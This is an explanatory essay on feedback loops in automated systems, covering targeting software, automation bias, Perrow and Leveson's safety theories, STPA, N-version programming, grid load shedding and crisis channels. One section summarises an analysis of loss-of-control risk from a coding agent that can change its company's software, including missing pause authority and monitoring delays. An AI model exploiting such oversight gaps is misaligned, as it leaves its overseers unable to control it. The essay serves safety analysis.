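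Reviewers can correct a model only if their rejections are used to train it. The Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank, reviewed Israel's 2021 campaign in Gaza and found that analysts had discarded intelligence they judged not to indicate a target. The Gospel, Israel's targeting software, therefore had examples of targets to train on but none of things that weren't targets. Rejecting a recommendation in such a system prevents one strike, but the software may repeat the mistake.

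### When people trusted the machine and when they didn't

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, though he said afterwards that he had been far from certain. He later explained that he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the new system, and ground radar, which was separate from the satellites, had not confirmed the launches. Investigators traced the warning to sunlight reflected from clouds.

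In the 2003 Iraq war, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. The Patriot's automated systems failed to tell friendly aircraft from enemy missiles. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. The organisation's habit of relying on automatic settings made the accidents more likely. A crew that believes a missile is approaching also has little time to look for contrary evidence, and may die if it waits too long.

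People can also be wrong to overrule a machine. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Teaching operators to distrust machines would therefore cause some disasters, even though it would prevent others.

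In an opinion piece for Military Times, Mikey Dickerson, a former head of the U.S. Digital Service, describes how operators of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine introduced in 1982, learned to dismiss its warnings. The machine often stopped with a poorly explained error message, and the operator had to press P to continue. The messages rarely meant anything, so operators did this dozens of times a day or more. Software faults led to six overdoses, three of them fatal. One operator restarted the machine several times without knowing that each restart gave the patient another overdose.

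Pressing P was a reasonable habit for operators who knew only what the screen displayed. An operator who saw 40 harmless messages a day would see 10,000 in a year of 250 working days. The machine required human approval every time, but the operators had no information that could have led them to refuse.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why it is difficult to supervise an automated system. Engineers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then ask a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people can't pay close attention for long when almost nothing happens, and they lose skills they rarely use. They also have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which is when the job needs the most skill. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training,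 because their operators get so little practice.

She also noted that a person cannot check a computer's decisions in real time if the computer works faster, or uses more information, than the person can follow. The reviewer can then judge only whether the result looks acceptable, which would be a weak check on a target recommendation because a plausible mistake also looks acceptable.

Experiments support part of her argument. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors by following automation when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Improving a model can therefore make its remaining mistakes harder to catch. The improvement may still be worthwhile. If a model's error rate falls from 10% to 2% while the share of errors that reviewers catch falls from 50% to 20%, uncaught errors fall from 5% to 1.6% of cases.

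### Experiments with machine advice

Horowitz and Kahn tested how readily 9,000 adults in nine countries followed machine recommendations. Participants saw an aircraft for a few seconds and decided from the shape of its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, described as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Half of the recommendations, chosen at random, were wrong.

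People with a middling level of knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to switch answers after its advice, with an estimated chance of 25%, compared with 20% for those with the least and 16% for those with the most. The researchers compare this to the overconfidence of beginners in other subjects. Switching wasn't necessarily a mistake, since half the advice was right. Participants had also identified only 53% of aircraft correctly in practice rounds, when guessing would give 50%, so many had little reason to prefer their own answer.

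Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In rounds where participants could see enough to check the answer, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%. These are percentages of all trials in those rounds, including trials where the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% and 18%, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

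Neither rate measures how many of the AI's errors a reviewer would catch, because someone whose first answer is wrong can agree with wrong advice without switching. During practice rounds, cadets were wrong 23% of the time and the public 48%. If their first answers in the experiment were wrong as often, cadets would have missed about 31% of the AI's errors and the public 66%. In both groups, most of the missed errors would have come from people's own misjudgements rather than from switching to the AI's answer. Training people to do the task well may therefore matter more than warning them about automation bias.

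The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but that figure seems to overstate their distrust. The researchers write that they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. The cadets should have had about 524 trials with AI advice in the easier rounds, and about half of those should have involved a disagreement, but the analysis includes 516. It therefore appears to count many people as rejecting advice they already agreed with.

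The researchers suggest that the cadets may have done better because of their training, but the cadets also took the survey three years after the public did and knew more about AI, which could also explain the difference. No lives depended on their answers, and cadets are not experienced officers under pressure to produce targets. The result is therefore weaker evidence that soldiers in combat will resist bad advice than that people are able to.

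### What a reviewer needs

The reviewer needs enough information to tell a good recommendation from a bad one, including how reliable the system has been in similar conditions. Cadets used such information, switching answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser had reportedly undergone extensive testing and 4.6% when it was still in testing. Kahn and colleagues cite research which found that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding, and that the best designs make people check the answer for themselves.

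To check a machine's recommendation, the reviewer needs evidence from another source, as Petrov had from ground radar, and enough time to examine it. Forming a judgement before seeing the recommendation may also help. Participants in both experiments did this, but neither experiment tested whether the order mattered.

Reviewers also need the authority to reject a recommendation. The officers in +972 Magazine's account said they had to treat Lavender's output essentially as an order. Under such a rule, even an officer who noticed a mistake might not stop the strike. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that standard procedures can require soldiers to trust software more than its accuracy justifies. The fault would then lie with senior commanders rather than with an individual's automation bias.

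Even a reviewer with all of this may miss a feedback loop. As with skewed patrol records, each recommendation can look well supported on its own, and an officer who approves one target at a time cannot easily see that the overall pattern is wrong.

Whether human approval prevents runaway therefore depends on the share of errors that reviewers catch and on the feedback loop's gain without review. The accounts of Lavender and Maven give neither figure. But a minimum review time for each case can limit the damage even if reviewers catch no errors. Twenty reviewers who must spend half an hour on each target can approve at most 320 in an eight-hour day, however many the software recommends. This would cap the number of strikes, though the share of wrong targets could still rise.

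## How safety engineering analyses coupled systems

Testing components one at a time can miss a danger that comes from how they combine, and so can approving targets one at a time. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, the American sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of accidents that arise this way. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some technologies will eventually have a serious accident, however hard people try to prevent it.

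### Why Perrow expected accidents

Perrow's theory depends on two properties of a system. Interactive complexity means parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot quickly understand. His encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* lists its signs, including feedback loops, controls that act on one another, and instruments that show what is happening only indirectly. Tight coupling means there is little slack. The process cannot be delayed, its steps have to follow a fixed order, and a part that fails has few substitutes.

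A system must be both complex and tightly coupled to be prone to the accidents Perrow described. A dam is tightly coupled but simple. If part of it gives way, the failure spreads fast, but the cause is easy to identify. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since someone can replace an absent teacher and a dean can reverse a bad decision.

Designers normally plan for the failure of any single part of a system. Small failures that combine are harder to plan for. A plant with 100 parts has 4,950 possible pairs of failures and 161,700 possible groups of three. Engineers can test every part and perhaps every pair, but not every group of three. Most combinations would do no harm. If a few would, operators may first encounter one during an emergency, and tight coupling leaves them no time to work out what is happening.

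The accident at Three Mile Island involved four failures, and Perrow thought the plant could easily have coped with any one of them alone. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The instruments gave correct but misleading readings, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. Over half the core melted. According to Perrow, all of it might have melted without the insight of someone who arrived about two hours into the accident.

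Safety devices are also parts, so adding one to the plant with 100 parts creates 4,950 new groups of three. Perrow wrote that an extra alarm and fire suppressor "might just allow three more unexpected interactions", in a passage Collins quotes in *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents*. Amazon's outage in October 2025 supports his suspicion, because it began with a clash between copies of a program that the company ran for safety.

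Perrow wanted society to abandon the most dangerous of these systems, scale them back, or redesign them with simpler interactions and more slack. He did not claim that the accidents his theory describes were common. He excluded the Challenger space shuttle, Bhopal, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez oil spill, because he thought designers, managers and workers had made large, avoidable mistakes in each case. The Ohio blackout of 2003 is a mixed case by that standard, since the utility could have trimmed its trees.

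### Organisations with good records

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others replied by studying organisations that did dangerous work with very few accidents. Their examples included air traffic control, electricity grid management and two American aircraft carriers. They credited the good records to habits such as paying close attention to small failures, learning from experience, and deferring to whoever knows most about a problem. On a carrier, for example, even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing.

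Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and her co-authors criticized both sides in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009). They pointed out that the sailor can only call off a landing, which is almost always safe because a carrier usually has little other traffic around it. At a busy airport, a pilot who breaks off a landing may come too close to an aircraft taking off.

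Data centres in Virginia each switched to backup power to protect themselves, but together they pushed up the voltage on the grid. Giving local operators or programs the authority to stop is therefore safe only if stopping doesn't create a hazard elsewhere.

It is also hard to tell whether these organisations' habits made them safe, because the researchers chose them for their good safety records. Leveson and colleagues add that the organisations knew almost everything about their technology and rarely changed it. A police department or utility that retrains a model every few months does not work under those conditions.

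In 1993, the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against accidents and near misses involving American nuclear weapons. Perrow reports that Sagan found the high-reliability account inadequate. Training was ineffective, and organisations often failed to learn from accidents, partly because groups within them protected their own interests. Sagan later argued that redundant safety devices may do more harm than good.

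Perrow had a stake in that verdict. Leveson and colleagues think the same near misses could be evidence of good luck or good defences. They also note that no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than 60 years. That record is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem, because even if the chance of an accidental detonation were 3% a year, there would be about a one-in-six chance of 60 years without one.

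### Whether coupling can be measured

A fair test of Perrow's theory must measure complexity and coupling independently of accidents. Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have inferred both properties partly from how often each kind of system had accidents, and called this a "possible circularity". Leveson and colleagues add that he defined the properties vaguely and gave each industry a single position on his chart. By his scheme, aircraft should be riskier than mines, but commercial aviation has a very low accident rate and mining has historically been dangerous.

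They explain the mismatch by pointing out that engineers usually choose how tightly to couple a design. Air traffic control keeps aircraft far apart so that controllers have time to correct a mistake. A system can also be loosely coupled in one respect and tightly coupled in another. In the ground stop of November 2026, trouble at two remote sites spread across the network, but controllers still had time to land the aircraft already in the air.

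Coupling can also change within hours. In Ohio, operators had about an hour to act before the cascade sped up, and only minutes afterwards. Engineers can measure the properties that make up coupling in a particular design, such as how much spare capacity the neighbouring lines have and how long an overloaded line stays in service. These measurements avoid Perrow's circularity because they do not depend on accident records.

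### Accidents as failures of control

Leveson and her co-authors think that both sides of the debate confuse safety with reliability. A component is reliable if it does what its specification requires. Every component of NASA's Mars Polar Lander did so, but the spacecraft still crashed. When it extended its legs, the movement produced false signals in the sensors that detect touchdown. Engineers expected these signals, but the software's requirements didn't mention them, so the program registered a landing and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface.

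Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. A safe system has constraints, such as a minimum distance between aircraft, and controllers that enforce them. A controller can be a program, a person, a company or a regulator. Each controller acts on a process model, which is its information about the current state of what it controls. Feedback keeps that information up to date. Accidents often happen when the process model is wrong, as it was in the lander.

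The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method of hazard analysis based on this theory. Older methods usually study each component separately, estimate how likely it is to fail, and combine the results. According to the handbook, this works only under certain assumptions, one of which is that the components are not subject to feedback loops.

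### A forecast that disconnects homes

Suppose a city gets all its electricity through a connection that can safely carry 1,000 megawatts. On winter evenings, a learned model forecasts demand for the next half hour. If the forecast is above 1,000 megawatts, a program sheds load, meaning it disconnects enough neighbourhoods to remove the excess. Each neighbourhood gets its power back after an hour.

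STPA begins with losses, meaning anything that the people affected by a system want to avoid. Here, the losses include deaths from cold, damage to the connection and a citywide blackout. The analysts then name the hazards, which are states of the whole system that could lead to a loss. One hazard is that the connection carries more than 1,000 megawatts. Another is that homes have no power although there is room for them. Leveson and Thomas warn against listing component failures at this stage, because this makes other causes easier to overlook. The analysts then reverse each hazard to get a constraint. The connection must not carry more than 1,000 megawatts, and homes must have power when there is room for them.

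Next, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each part and what information comes back. Written as a table, its arrows would be:

| From | To | What passes between them |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting model | Shedding program | Expected demand |
| Shedding program | Neighbourhood switches | Commands to disconnect or reconnect |
| Neighbourhood switches | Homes | Electricity, or none |
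| Homes | Meters | Electricity used |
| Meters | Forecasting model | Latest readings |
| Meters | Training records | Each evening's readings |
| Engineers | Forecasting model | New versions trained on those records |
| Operator | Shedding program | Command to pause |

The first five rows form a loop. The forecast determines which homes have power, and those homes' electricity use affects the next forecast. A slower loop runs through the training records.

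In the third step, the analysts examine each command and ask how it could be unsafe. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, lists four ways, which for the command to disconnect could be:

| Type of unsafe command | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | Everyone stays connected although demand is about to exceed 1,000 megawatts |
| Given when it causes a hazard | Homes lose power although there is room for them |
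| Too early or too late | Homes lose power only after the connection has overheated |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Homes stay without power after the shortage has ended |

The operator's command to pause needs the same treatment. An operator who saw dozens of harmless shedding notices every winter might stop reading them and pause the program too late. Therac-25 operators stopped reading error messages in the same way.

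The fourth step is to work out how each unsafe command could arise. Suppose demand is steady at 990 megawatts, but the model forecasts 1,024. The program then disconnects 24 megawatts unnecessarily. An analyst working from a list of components and their failures would probably call this minor, since a 3.4% forecast error has only left some homes without power for an hour.

The diagram, however, has an arrow from the homes to the meters, so the analysts also have to consider what happens when the power returns. The homes have gone cold, so all their heaters run at once. Suppose that each megawatt disconnected leads to 1.5 megawatts of extra demand for the half hour after the power returns. Reconnecting the 24 megawatts then adds 36, which would bring demand to 1,026. The program has to disconnect 26 megawatts elsewhere, and an hour later those homes cause an even larger surge.

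| Hour | Megawatts disconnected if the first forecast is 1,016 | Megawatts disconnected if the first forecast is 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 24 |
| 2 | 14 | 26 |
| 3 | 11 | 29 |
| 4 | 6.5 | 33.5 |
| 6 | 0 | 50 |
| 8 | 0 | 88 |

The 10 megawatts of spare capacity absorb part of each surge. The outages shrink if the program starts by disconnecting less than 20 megawatts and grow if it starts with more. They then keep growing until demand falls overnight or the operator steps in, even if the model forecasts each surge exactly from the second hour onwards. The program follows its rule and the switches work, so someone looking for a failed component would find only the forecast error from the first hour.

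The slower loop has the opposite effect. On an evening when customers would have used 1,050 megawatts, the program disconnects 50 and the meters record 1,000. A model trained on such evenings forecasts 1,000 for the next one, so the program disconnects nobody and the connection carries 50 megawatts over its limit. The records leave out demand from homes without power, much as police records leave out unreported crimes in districts without patrols.

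The analysts then turn these scenarios into requirements. Engineers would have to add the disconnected demand back into the records before training a new model. The program would have to reconnect homes in small batches, for example 6 megawatts every half hour, so that each surge fits within the spare capacity. With 24 megawatts to restore, the last homes would wait an extra hour and a half, which conflicts with the constraint that homes must have power when there is capacity to supply them.

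### What the drawing leaves out

The diagram shows that the loop exists but not whether it runs away. If each disconnected megawatt added 0.8 megawatts on its return instead of 1.5, the diagram would be the same, but each outage would be smaller than the last. Analysts using STPA therefore also have to calculate the loop gain, which requires data on how much power homes draw when reconnected after an outage.

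The analysts would also miss the loop if their diagram left out people's heaters, since that would remove the arrow that closes it. Leveson and Thomas advise drawing the system's boundary around the parts that its designers have some control over, and an analyst who applied this strictly might exclude the heaters. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (2025), Thomas acknowledges that newcomers may get stuck on the fourth step, and proposes a more formal procedure that helps to reveal gaps.

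An engineer who knew how cold homes behave could find this loop without STPA. The handbook says that in every comparison, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, in much less time and for much less money. But the handbook was written by people who promote STPA, and it refers readers to presentations at STPA workshops. Comparisons by researchers with no stake in the method would be more convincing.

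### Twenty-seven programs with shared mistakes

Another common precaution is to have one program check another. A spare copy of the same program does not protect against a bug in that program, as FirstEnergy found when its backup server failed too. In 1978, researchers proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and the computer uses the answer most of the programs give. The method relies on the programs failing independently.

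Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether 27 independently written programs failed independently. Each program went through a million tests, according to Ganssle, an engineer who writes about embedded software. The programs were individually very reliable, but two or more failed on the same input far more often than if their failures had been independent. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, though only for the problem they had set.

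Suppose three programs decide by majority vote, and each fails on one input in 1,000. If their failures are independent, the majority will be wrong on about 3 inputs in a million. Now suppose a tenth of each program's failures come from difficult inputs on which all three fail. The majority will then be wrong on about 102 inputs in a million, or 34 times as often. Voting still helps, because a single program would fail on 1,000 in a million, but anyone who assumed independence would greatly overestimate the benefit.

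Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misdescribing the work. A follow-up paper, *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990), examined the faults behind the shared failures and concluded that minor differences in how the programmers worked would have done little to prevent those faults.

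Testing can't show that a system will almost never fail, as Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would need about three billion hours of testing without a failure, which would take over 340,000 years on one machine.

Language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started to experiment with many versions of a program again. If the same language model writes every version, the versions may share even more mistakes than those written by 27 people did. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that agents built on similar models can fail on the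 same inputs. They add that agents may reinforce one another's errors instead of checking them independently, so their agreement creates false confidence.

Shared mistakes also limit how much a second model can weaken a feedback loop. Suppose each pass through the loop multiplies errors by 1.2, and a checking model catches 30% of the errors that it wouldn't make itself. If it shares none of the first model's errors, the multiplier falls to 0.84 and the errors shrink. If it shares half, it catches only 15% of all errors, and the multiplier is 1.02, so the errors still grow. In the load-shedding example, a second forecast trained on the same meter readings would also leave out the homes without power. A count of disconnected homes would be a better check, because it comes from a different source.

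### Applying these methods to AI

Matthijs Maas (2018) and Federico Bianchi and colleagues (2023) applied Perrow's theory to AI, and Roel Dobbe (2022) drew on Leveson's approach. *Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems* (Osoba, Boudreaux and Yeung, 2020) uses predictive policing to argue that auditors should examine whole decision systems. An auditor who looked only at the forecasting algorithm could find it fair and miss the patrol loop, which begins earlier, with the decision about where police look for crime. Osoba and colleagues admit that research programmes like theirs often use a map of the whole system just to choose individual algorithms to audit.

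*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes a similar point about STPA and AI, that each AI system may operate exactly as its developers trained it to and still lead to a hazard. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) recommends STPA for AI in safety-related systems for much the same reason, but adds that AI can make protective equipment more effective.

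Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, give a more detailed example. They analysed an invented AI company, based on published safety policies, regulations and research, whose coding agent can change the company's own software. They decided against fault trees, which trace an accident back to component failures, because control might be lost gradually without any clear trigger. They also decided against estimating probabilities, because there are no past catastrophes of this kind.

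One analysis combined STPA with two related methods. The first involves checking published plans for missing controllers and missing feedback, and the second examines how ordinary variations in people's work can gradually weaken safeguards. The check of published plans found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. For example, the plans named someone who could expand the agent's use before an audit, but nobody who could reduce it, nobody responsible for reporting incidents and nobody with the authority to pause the agent. Another concern was a 30-minute delay in monitoring, during which an agent acting every ten seconds would complete 180 actions.

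These gaps are in public documents, and Carlucci and colleagues stress that companies may have filled them without saying so. They also expect other analysts to find different hazards in the same material. Their approach would still take little work to apply to policing or infrastructure. Anyone could read a police department's published rules on forecasting software and look for who may suspend the forecasts and what information would lead them to do it.

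Models that change are harder to analyse, because retraining can make a diagram of the system out of date. Researchers have extended STPA to software that adapts while it runs by analysing both the part that makes the changes and the part it changes. In the load-shedding example, the analysts would treat installing a new model as a separate command, which can be unsafe in the same four ways. For instance, engineers might install a model trained on uncorrected records, or wait too long to replace an old one after thousands of homes have switched to electric heating.

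Nobody can write a full specification for a learned model. An engineer can state exactly when a protective relay should open, but a demand forecasting model is trained on examples because nobody knows the rule. STPA partly avoids this difficulty by placing constraints on the whole system, so the limit of 1,000 megawatts applies whichever model makes the forecast. But to show that the system will stay within the limit, engineers still have to know how wrong the forecast can be.

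One approach is to use a model only in conditions its developers have tested. Al-Refai and colleagues cite ISO 21448, a vehicle safety standard, which emphasizes defining these conditions, detecting when the system has left them, and switching to a safe fallback. Feedback makes this harder because the software's own actions can create untested conditions. For example, a forecasting model trained before the city used load shedding has no data on thousands of cold homes regaining power at once. The date and temperature would match an ordinary winter evening, so the check for untested conditions also has to include what the software did in the past hour.

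## Ways to weaken or stop a loop

Once engineers have found a feedback loop, they can lower its gain, cap its output, slow it down or cut the connection that closes it. Suppose an error starts at a size of 1 and grows by 20% a day. After 20 days, each change would have a different result:

| Change to the loop | Size of the error after 20 days |
|---|---|
| None | 38 |
| Lower the gain from 1.2 to 0.9 | 0.1 |
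| Cap the output at 5 | 5 |
| Slow the loop to one turn a week | 1.4 |
| Cut the connection on day 10 | 6.2, with no further growth |

Lowering the gain is the only change that makes the error shrink. In the weekly loop, the error would still reach 38, but it would take 20 weeks, which may give someone time to find the fault. Slowing a loop can backfire if it delays negative feedback, as it did with the controller that relied on hour-old temperatures. Cutting the connection leaves an error of 6.2, which someone still has to correct.

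### Lowering the gain in patrol records

Police could start by recording why an officer was at the scene of each incident, such as a resident's call, a forecast, a random assignment or the officer's own choice. They would also have to log patrols that found nothing, because the correction that weights records by the chance of a patrol depends on how often officers visited each district. The main drawback is the time officers would spend on these records, and some officers will enter whichever reason is quickest to select.

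Patrol logs contain no data on places officers didn't go. A department can fill that gap by assigning some patrols at random. Suppose it runs 100 patrols a week, and officers discover an incident on 10% of patrols in district A and 30% in district B. The correct split between A and B is 25:75, but feedback has sent every patrol to B. The department now assigns ten patrols by coin toss, so an average of five go to A. Those five find 0.5 incidents a week instead of the 1.5 they would have found in B, which reduces the weekly total from 30 to 29, or by about 3%.

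After a year, the department has made about 260 patrols in A and found about 26 incidents, so it can estimate A's rate at 10%, give or take 3.6 percentage points. After a month, it would have found about two incidents, too few for a useful estimate. With random patrols, the department can therefore identify a badly neglected district within a year, but it would need much longer to distinguish a rate of 10% from one of 11%.

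The department also has to keep the random results separate. If it adds them to the main database and divides the other 90 patrols in proportion to all records, A's share of patrols settles at 7.3%, above zero but far below 25%, because most new records still come from B. If it estimates crime from the random patrols alone, A gets a quarter of the other 90, as it should.

Random patrols also bring police stops to people in places with little crime, a harm that counting lost incidents leaves out. They don't correct for officers who stop people more readily in one district than in another. Random selection would suit building or pollution inspections better, because an inspector can apply the same checklist at every site.

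Random choices can also help settle a dispute about when to assess public algorithms. Some experts want an assessment before an agency adopts the software, while others reply that nobody has enough information at that stage. Henderson and colleagues suggest that random choices can supply the missing evidence after adoption, so the agency can expand the system, change it or abandon it. They compare this to adaptive clinical trials, in which early results limit how many patients receive an ineffective treatment. But they also list feedback loops among the problems researchers must solve before such methods suit government work.

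### Keeping a comparison group

A department could also continue to plan patrols in some districts by the older method, without the software. Those districts would need separate records from the rest, whereas the two methods in the Los Angeles trial shared theirs.

It is hard to get enough districts for a reliable comparison. Suppose crime in a typical district rises or falls by about 20% a year for reasons unrelated to patrols. With five districts in each group, the groups would have to differ by about 25% before the result could be distinguished from chance. With 50 in each, a difference of about 8% would be enough. In Los Angeles, crime fell by 7.4% on days when police used the algorithm, so most cities could not detect an effect of that size in a single year.

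A runaway loop should be easier to detect than a modest fall in crime. If patrols in the software's districts became steadily more concentrated while victim surveys showed no change in where crime happened, a city might notice within a few years, even with a small comparison group. However, some residents would go without the software's benefits, if it has any, and crime may move between the groups and blur the comparison.

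### Retries and software updates

In computer networks, engineers can lower a loop's gain by limiting how often programs retry failed requests. In the earlier example, two retries per request kept a server overloaded after a five-second freeze ended.

If each program may repeat at most a tenth of its requests, the 800 new requests a second can grow to no more than 880. The server can handle 1,000, so the queue clears in under 40 seconds. In normal conditions, when perhaps one request in 100 fails, programs never reach the limit. The drawback is that during a serious fault, most users whose first attempt fails see an error message because the program doesn't try again.

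A limit on the number of retries does not stop them from arriving all at once. Suppose 10,000 programs lose their connection together and all try again exactly five seconds later. A server that can answer 1,000 requests a second needs ten seconds to answer them all. If each program gives up after two seconds, about 8,000 go unanswered and try again together. If each program instead waits a random time of up to 20 seconds before retrying, about 500 requests arrive each second, which the server can easily handle. Users then wait an average of ten seconds before their programs try again, rather than five.

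New software can introduce the same fault into every machine at once, so companies often release it in stages. If a manufacturer sent a faulty update to only 1% of the electric-car chargers in the earlier example, the shared error would be 0.1 megawatts instead of 10, and engineers could withdraw the update before it did much harm.

A staged release is much worse at revealing a loop. Suppose the chargers would move the electricity price enough to give the loop a gain of 1.2 if they all used the new software, and that the gain is proportional to the number using it. At 1% of chargers the gain is 0.012, and at half of them it is only 0.6. The loop starts to run away when about 83% have the update, after many apparently successful stages. Engineers would therefore have to measure how much the price responds at each stage and calculate what will happen at full adoption. Staging also creates a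 security risk, because when an update repairs a flaw, the machines still waiting for it remain open to attack.

### Giving up part of a grid

Planned load shedding can stop a cascade by disconnecting a small part of the load. In the earlier example of three power lines, the first failure leaves the other two each 5 megawatts over its limit. Disconnecting 10 megawatts of customers, less than 5% of the total, brings both lines back to their limits. If the operator waits until a second line trips, the last line has to carry the whole load, and the operator has to disconnect 110 megawatts to bring it back to its limit.

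The task force that investigated the 2003 blackout reached a similar conclusion about Ohio. Outages harm hospitals and homes with medical equipment more than other customers, so the plan should specify, before an emergency, who will lose power. The plan also has to suit the danger, since disconnecting customers is the wrong remedy for high voltage, which was the problem in Spain.

Operators can also split a grid into islands so that a failure in one cannot spread to the next. Each island then has to balance its own supply and demand. Suppose region A generates 900 megawatts and uses 1,000, while region B generates 1,100 and uses 1,000. When operators cut the link between them, A has to disconnect 100 megawatts of customers within seconds, and B has to reduce its generation by the same amount. If either is too slow, the split itself causes a blackout.

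Permanent islands are also expensive to maintain. If the largest power plant in each of two regions produces 300 megawatts, a joined grid can keep 300 megawatts in reserve against the loss of either plant, while two separate grids would need 600 in total. Engineers therefore usually prefer to keep regions connected and plan where to separate them in an emergency.

Blocking two sites during the ground stop of November 2026 cut the feedback loop, partly because the rest of the air traffic network could function without them.

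### When switching off a controller is dangerous

A controller that causes trouble in one loop may be keeping another stable. The power plants that disconnected in Spain had been holding the voltage down, and the trading programs that firms stopped in 2010 had included many of the market's buyers.

Suppose a learned model controlling a group of batteries starts responding badly to prices while they are supplying 200 megawatts. Switching off the controller would remove all of that power at once, as if a power plant had failed. A safer fallback would reduce the output by 10 megawatts a minute, giving other generators 20 minutes to replace it. The batteries could then follow a simple fixed rule until engineers had repaired the model.

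Switching off software may also leave its effects in place. A police department that abandons a forecast still has the records the forecast helped create. If commanders go back to drawing maps from those records, patrols will follow much the same pattern.

People who take over from a controller also need recent practice, as Bainbridge warned. Engineers therefore have to design and test the switch-off as carefully as the controller. Equipment runs less efficiently during regular drills, but without them people would first try the fallback in an emergency.

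### Halting a market

An exchange can interrupt a loop between trading programs because every order passes through its computers. It can stop all the programs at once, so none gains an advantage by continuing to trade. The interruption can be as short as the five-second pause of May 2010.

Circuit breakers stop buyers as well as sellers, so they also block negative feedback. Suppose a fund holds shares in 500 companies and an exchange halts trading in 50 of them. Traders who normally buy the fund when it is cheaper than its shares can no longer calculate what those shares are worth. Some withdraw, and the fund's price falls further, which may trigger another halt. Halts that are each sensible can therefore cascade. Coordinating them would help, but it would also stop trading in companies that had no problem.

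Trading halts can affect behaviour before they begin. If traders know that an exchange will stop trading when prices fall by 7%, they have a reason to sell at 6% while they still can. A wider limit gives them less reason to rush but lets prices fall further before trading stops.

### Why two armies lack a circuit breaker

Scharre wrote in Foreign Policy that battlefields have no circuit breaker. Nobody could operate one, because that would take an authority able to see both armies' orders, stop both at the same moment and make sure that neither continued. Each side might prefer that both stop, but neither wants to stop first because an army that pauses alone risks losing its air defences or missiles.

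One side can lower the loop gain without the other's agreement, because the gain is the product of both sides' responses. If one country in the earlier runaway arms race halved its response to the other, the gain would fall from 1.44 to 0.72 and the race would settle. The restrained country would end up with 11.4 units of arms, about a quarter less than its rival's 15.7.

For an automated defence system, the same restraint might mean allowing software to shoot down incoming missiles but never to fire at the launcher. This removes the response most likely to provoke another attack, but it delays any strike on a launcher that is about to fire again. An opponent may also exploit the restraint, as rival models exploited GPT-5.2's in Payne's simulated crises.

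### Hotlines and the US–China channel

Crisis communication can lower the gain by changing how each side interprets the other's moves. Suppose messages persuade each country that 30% of the other's military activity is harmless or accidental, so each responds 30% less strongly. The gain then falls from 1.44 to 0.71 (1.44 × 0.7 × 0.7). This requires each government to believe the other, which is hard when lying would be useful. It also takes time, so a call between governments could help over several days of alerts and troop movements, but not in the 50 seconds before a missile reaches a ship.

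On 25 September 2026, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a communication channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. They agree on the substance, but the American version uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese version uses AI.

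A communication channel between the US and China could be useful after a cyber incident. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who imagines AI agents getting into sensitive infrastructure in one of the two countries. At present, he writes, it is unclear how the other government would assure the first that it was not attacking deliberately. An assurance sent through the channel could stop a retaliatory loop at the first step.

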